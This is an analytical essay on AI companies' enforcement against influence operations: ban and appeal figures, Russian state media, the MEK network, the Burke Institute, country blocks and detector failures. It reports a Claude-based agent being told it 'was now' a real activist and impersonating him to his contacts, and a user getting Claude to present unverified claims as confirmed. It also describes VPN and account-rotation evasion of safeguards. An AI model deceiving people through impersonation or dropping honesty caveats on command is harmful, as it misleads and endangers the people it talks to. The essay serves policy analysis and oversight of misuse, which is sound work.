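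Antonakaki and Ioannidis also placed campaigns in a simulated version of Telegram where AI agents ran every channel. All the detectors failed there, mainly because the ordinary channels sounded so alike. By the researchers' measure, these channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as real ones. Posts on real platforms may also become more alike as more people write with the same few models, which would make campaigns harder to detect.

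In some of the simulations, ordinary channels exposed to the campaign's posts began repeating its claims, and the detector flagged some of these channels as members of the campaign. Hamilton 68's list similarly mixed operators with sympathizers.

The evidence so far suggests that agents look coordinated by default, but that a quiet campaign can avoid detectors that rely only on public posts. AI companies can also see the prompts, at least while an operator stays with one company's model. Anthropic could see one user asking for fifty of the Kenyan tweets at a time, although on X they may have looked like the views of many people.

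### Bans, appeals and reversals

AI companies publish few figures on their own mistakes. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the total it gave for the previous six months, but does not explain the increase. Figures for the two earlier periods come from Anthropic's February 2025 and August 2025 reports.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals |
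|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11 |

Users were over three times as likely to win an appeal in early 2026 as in the previous six months. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. These explanations have opposite implications for users, and the totals aren't enough to distinguish between them.

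The error rate for bans is also unknown. The 42,000 reversals equal about 0.4% of the bans in the same period, but some people whom Anthropic wrongly banned probably did not appeal, and reviewers may have rejected some valid appeals. If all bans were wrong as often as reviewers reversed the appealed ones, there would have been about 1.2 million mistakes. That estimate is probably much too high, since spammers who opened hundreds of accounts have little reason to appeal.

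The totals combine every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so they do not show how many bans or reversals involved astroturfing.

The main statistics in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* cover government requests for data and reports of child abuse material, and do not show how often OpenAI bans somebody by mistake. For the first half of 2026, they include 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts and 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child abuse cases.

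In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a reply that appears to come from support staff acknowledged that a "known issue" had led the company to deactivate some accounts by mistake, but did not say how many. The user who started the thread complained that OpenAI was rejecting appeals without explanation. In *Pro account mistakenly banned on June 25* (2026), another user reported waiting for an answer to an appeal while the ban disrupted several days of study and personal projects. Neither case seems to have involved politics, and a software fault can cause wrongful bans under any rule. But a slow appeal would be almost useless to a campaign volunteer who lost her account in the last week before an election.

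A company could learn much more by rechecking a random sample of its bans, including those nobody appealed. The reviewers should not know the original investigator's reasoning, and the company should publish the results separately for each rule. A sample of 1,000 bans for fake personas would distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 10%.

Misses are harder to measure, but a company could borrow the method from the Telegram study. It could hire outsiders to run harmless test campaigns through its models and publish the share its systems detected. Those tests would probably overstate the company's real detection rate somewhat, because real operators may use methods the testers haven't thought of.

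## Russian state media, exiled opposition and bans by country

Deception is hard to detect, so an AI company may prefer to refuse certain customers based on where they are or who they work for. OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve people in Russia or China, and Anthropic also refuses companies elsewhere whose controlling owners are in those countries. These rules add more to rules about conduct for some operations than for others.

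### Editing for Russian state media

Anthropic said in its September 2026 threat report that it had banned four accounts whose users wrote for Russian state outlets, including Sputnik, RIA Novosti and the television network RT. The users had tried to hide their identities, but Anthropic linked them to the outlets with high confidence and matched some of Claude's text to published items.

A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova had Claude turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and social media posts into articles in Russian. A contractor used material from Telegram to write for Sputnik's Spanish-language service with Claude. An employee of a state-owned outlet asked Claude for headlines, screen captions and voiceover scripts, at least one of which aired. Anthropic also found a post by Sputnik Africa that matched Claude's text exactly.

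Almost any newsroom might ask a chatbot for this kind of help. Sputnik and RT publish under their own names, so their audiences can find out who funds them.

Some of the work was much worse. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, the former editor spread fabricated claims about the country's president, Maia Sandu. The editor's stories ran through a chain of Russian and Moldovan outlets, which made a single claim appear to be confirmed by several independent sources. The contractor also supplied a Telegram channel that posed as independent local commentary. In one of the state media operations, Claude flagged some claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed.

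Anthropic's current policy would prohibit all of that conduct for any customer, including a private company in Ohio.

| Work | Rule that applies to every customer |
|---|---|
| False claims about Sandu | No false political information (content) |
| Unverified claims presented as confirmed | No misleading information (content) |
| One story echoed through several outlets | No hiding a common source (behavior) |
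| Articles for a supposedly independent channel | No hiding a common source (behavior) |
| Captions, headlines and translations for RT and Sputnik | None |

Only an actor rule covers the last row. Anthropic has such a rule and does not serve Russian companies or their employees. The United States also targeted actors when it sanctioned the parent organizations of RT and Sputnik in September 2024. Anthropic does not say which rule it applied to which account.

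There is a reasonable case for refusing even the captions. The outlets that publish ordinary news also publish the fabrications, and Anthropic found that Claude let one staff member produce far more than they could alone. Time saved on captions can go into something worse. State media also have real audiences. Across all the influence operations in its report, Anthropic saw the widest genuine reach where state radio or television carried the material, while most covert networks drew little or no response. (The items it matched in this case included a Telegram post with only about 2,000 views, and it could not tell how much of the outlets' output had passed through Claude.)

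A large audience is not evidence that RT deceives people, and many of its viewers have chosen to watch it. Their right to receive RT doesn't oblige an American company to help produce it, and RT can have its captions written elsewhere. Anthropic may refuse to work for a government that is waging a war, and many people would think less of it if it didn't. Such a refusal is a decision about whom to do business with, and it would be clearer if Anthropic reported it separately from bans for deception.

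### An opposition group that impersonated an activist

The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, usually called the MEK, is an exiled group that wants to overthrow Iran's government. The United States classed it as a terrorist organization until 2012, but it has prominent Western supporters. Anthropic linked the MEK and its political front to a network that used a shared AI agent built on Claude. At least four people in the network worked for the front's official media.

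The agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to learn his style. A user then told it, in Persian, that it was now the activist and had it hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not know that an AI was helping to write the replies. The impersonation accounts also sent an invented breaking news headline to more than 30 people at once.

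The network also scraped more than 500 social media channels to profile people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. It analyzed nearly 52,000 archived messages to write psychological profiles of dozens of these people. It made videos in which AI-generated "ordinary Iranians" promoted the plan of Maryam Rajavi, the front's leader. It also ran Instagram accounts whose early posts avoided mentioning the group.

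Someone who wants Iran's government to fall might excuse much of this, since dissidents there have to work in secret. Secrecy can protect the speaker, as anonymity protected Margaret McIntyre. But the activist's contacts thought they were talking to a man they knew, and what they said went into files that could get them arrested if leaked. They would face the same risk whatever cause the operators served.

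Anthropic banned the accounts but did not say it had banned the organization, though it did say this about the French agency LKM. So a translator for the group who had no part in the impersonation may still be able to use Claude. Anthropic also could not verify how far the group's leaders controlled the work. That would have mattered under a rule against listed organizations, but the ban on impersonation applied either way.

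The same report covers three accounts that Anthropic tied to Iranian state propaganda bodies, which also disguised their messages as the views of foreign writers and ordinary citizens. Banning both sides is some evidence that Anthropic applies the rule regardless of the cause a user supports. Anthropic also banned an account that it linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a US partner. That user ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and ghostwrote testimony for the UN Human Rights Council.

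Anthropic tied only three of the report's nine influence operations to the Russian or Iranian state. A list of hostile states would not have covered the other six, which involved a French agency, a Turkish company, lone operators in Kenya and Bangladesh, the MEK and the United Arab Emirates.

### A think tank made of copied articles

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) concerns the International Burke Institute. Its website described it as an "expert community" with an address in Israel and claimed the support of scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that had promoted the institute and very likely originated in Russia.

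OpenAI reviewed 36 of the articles that the Burke Institute's site linked to its experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One was a Cambridge University Press article on the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor, which the site credited to the wrong professor. It attributed another, from the Migration Policy Institute, to an Australian professor of food chemistry, possibly because her name resembled a real author's.

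This scholarship was mixed with hostile reports on Western countries and a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. One article called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light. Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colors.

ChatGPT had written none of the articles. The operators used it mainly to write social media posts that linked to the site and replies to Substack users, which usually ended with a request to follow the institute. They also used it to generate German posts critical of Ukraine for a Telegram channel and logos for a dozen such channels.

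Most of this would have been hard to detect with a content rule. The copied articles may well be accurate, and a post that recommends one looks like any think tank's publicity. The site plagiarized the articles, but OpenAI could discover that only by comparing them with the originals outside ChatGPT. The prompts revealed more, because the operators wrote in Russian and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic signs that they were Russian. An honest translator might also ask for natural English, but would have less reason to hide her nationality from readers of an institute that claimed to be Israeli.

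OpenAI's country block gave it a simpler ground for the ban, but the operators had used VPNs to get around the block. Their location also did not show who ran the institute. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but said it could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. They may have been partners or may have believed in the institute, and a headline about a Russian campaign would harm them either way.

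The posts had few views, but the Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

### Blocks by country and by owner

According to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), Anthropic's regional rules exclude people physically in unsupported countries, companies registered there (including their employees abroad), and companies anywhere controlled by people or organizations from those countries. Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet in exile, wrote the explanation because in November 2026 Russian media mistook the existing rules for new ones.

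Before September 2025, Anthropic already refused service to companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, but some continued to use Claude through subsidiaries in other countries, according to RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster. That month, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed that gap by barring organizations whose ownership puts them under control from unsupported regions, including any that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from those regions. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* described the change as a first for a major American AI company.

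Anthropic's main reason was that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It thought companies would find this pressure hard to resist wherever they operated and whatever their staff wanted. These companies might use Claude to build tools that ended up serving an army or a spy agency, or train competing models on Claude's output (distillation).

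An executive put Anthropic's lost revenue from the rule in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that no other leading AI company restricted sales to Chinese-controlled firms. Giving up that much revenue suggests that the security concern is sincere, although Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models.

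None of these reasons is about political manipulation, and the ownership rule seems to have done little to prevent it. Anthropic found the nine influence operations through tips and its own investigations, and it does not report that ownership led it to any of them. A propaganda contractor can also use a personal account, which has no shareholders to check.

Country blocks are also easy to get around. The operators at Iran's propaganda bodies registered using VPNs and foreign phone numbers. They then repeatedly told Claude where they were and which institution they worked for, which exposed them more than the block did. Anthropic says other operators have rotated accounts or reached Claude through services that mask their location.

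A block also makes VPN use less informative, because a student in Moscow who wants help with her chemistry homework has to hide her location just as a propagandist does. If Anthropic served Russia, an investigator would have more reason to wonder why a user there pretended to be in Finland.

### Who the blocks stop

In the fall of 2026, Anthropic appeared to enforce its regional limits more strictly. Users in Russia began reporting bans on October 1, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). One was an e-commerce manager at Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, and another had been paying $200 a month for more than a year. Cherkesova's *Anthropic усилила блокировки Claude* reported that users in Hong Kong had also lost access, even through VPNs. These users broke Anthropic's rules just by using Claude, so the bans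 were not mistakes, but nothing in the reports suggests that they were running influence operations.

Later that month, some people outside Russia reported bans that are harder to justify. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected complaints from users whom Anthropic had asked to verify their identity with a document and a face scan. One said he was a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. Anthropic blocked him as soon as he uploaded his Russian passport, two days after charging him for his subscription.

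Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia described similar problems. One published a letter in which Anthropic's security team said its systems had detected "a large number of signals" of a violation, without naming one. Another said his appeal had failed. Chinese citizens had mixed results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* found that some had kept their accounts after showing a Chinese passport.

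Anthropic's regional policy does not mention nationality. The company says it uses identity checks for security and compliance, but as of October 30 it had not addressed the complaints or confirmed that nationality was the cause, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). If the man in New Zealand gave a complete account, his ban was wrongful under Anthropic's own rules. But he may have signed up before emigrating, and Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a ground for a ban. Or he may work for a Russian company. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which explanation is correct, and the company has not publicly acknowledged a mistake in any of these cases.

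Anthropic should at least tell such users which rule they broke. Its usage policy forbids customers from discriminating by national origin, so it would look hypocritical if it turned out to be banning people because of their citizenship.

None of the users in these accounts is identified as a dissident or journalist, but dissidents and journalists may still have been affected. Someone hiding from a government has good reason to avoid uploading a passport and face scan, or complaining publicly about a chatbot. State operators can get around the rules more easily because they have money and colleagues who can get a foreign phone number. Blocked users may also turn to unofficial resellers. Anthropic found one group that advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details.

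The loss can be substantial for a small newsroom. Meduza translates its articles from Russian into English with an AI model it does not name, and an editor reviews each draft. A reporter in Moscow who did the same with Claude would be breaking the rules, as would one in Tbilisi whose employer was still registered in Russia. The Sputnik contractor also translated and rewrote news, so a block that stops the contractor would stop these reporters too.

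Anthropic runs verification programs for security researchers and biologists who need more access than its safeguards normally allow. It could offer something similar to exiled journalists and human rights groups, perhaps through organizations that already know them. Sanctions might make that difficult for people still in Iran, but not for a Russian reporter in Georgia.

### What happened after ChatGPT refused

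A user who is blocked or refused help may also switch to another model, as the Chinese operation against Sanae Takaichi suggests. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help with a plan that already had six parts, including fake complaints from foreign residents and attacks on Takaichi's supposed far-right links. After ChatGPT refused, the user returned with a status report that covered five of the six. ChatGPT had thus refused to help improve a plan that the user had largely written.

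OpenAI found memes and videos that matched the report, but they did not appear to come from its models. On Pixiv, a Japanese art site, one account labeled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so the operators probably used another company's tool.

The user's other reports described a much larger operation, with 300 operators in one province and similar teams elsewhere. According to one, teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, and with YOLOv8, a program that recognizes objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. There is also no evidence that anyone used those models on the Takaichi campaign after ChatGPT refused, and people could have done the planning themselves. But the unit had alternatives that OpenAI could not monitor or switch off.

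By then, both language models were at least nine months old, but that hardly matters for writing short insults. The newest closed models have a bigger advantage on harder tasks, though it doesn't last long. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) estimated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

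With its safeguards removed, Opus 4.7 completed more than half of Anthropic's test tasks in April. If a three-month gap also holds for running influence operations, a model about as capable may already be available to download. General benchmarks are only a rough guide to this, but a ban probably delays an operator's access to new abilities by months rather than years.

### What bans still achieve

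After a ban, an operator who wants to run a large open-weight model privately needs suitable hardware and someone to maintain it, while one who stays with ChatGPT or Claude needs new accounts and phone numbers. The Chinese police unit could presumably afford all this, but the lone operator in Bangladesh, who was running 29 accounts, might find it a burden. No one has measured how many operations give up for these reasons.

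The Takaichi campaign's failure is not good evidence that ChatGPT's refusal worked. None of the videos OpenAI found on one of the campaign's YouTube channels had more than four views. The user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, which is a more likely cause of the failure. The data center campaign also failed to find an audience, even though ChatGPT helped its operators.

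The better argument for enforcement is that the companies learn from it. OpenAI began with some social media posts about the Burke Institute and uncovered the copied articles, the false experts and a dozen Telegram channels. The Chinese user's status reports led its investigators to a smear campaign against three dissidents and to accounts on the social network Bluesky that appeared to impersonate Li Ying and other critics of the Chinese government. Readers can now check the institute's articles, and platforms can look for connected accounts.

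The companies learn this only while the operators keep using their products. The Chinese user came back to ChatGPT for help with a report even though the unit had apparently tried open-weight models, so the product was still worth the risk to the user. If OpenAI had closed the account after the October request, it would probably never have seen that report. A company could sometimes do better by refusing the harmful requests and watching the account before banning it. That would be hard to defend if the operators used the time to build files on dissidents, or if the company read the chats of someone who turned out to be innocent.
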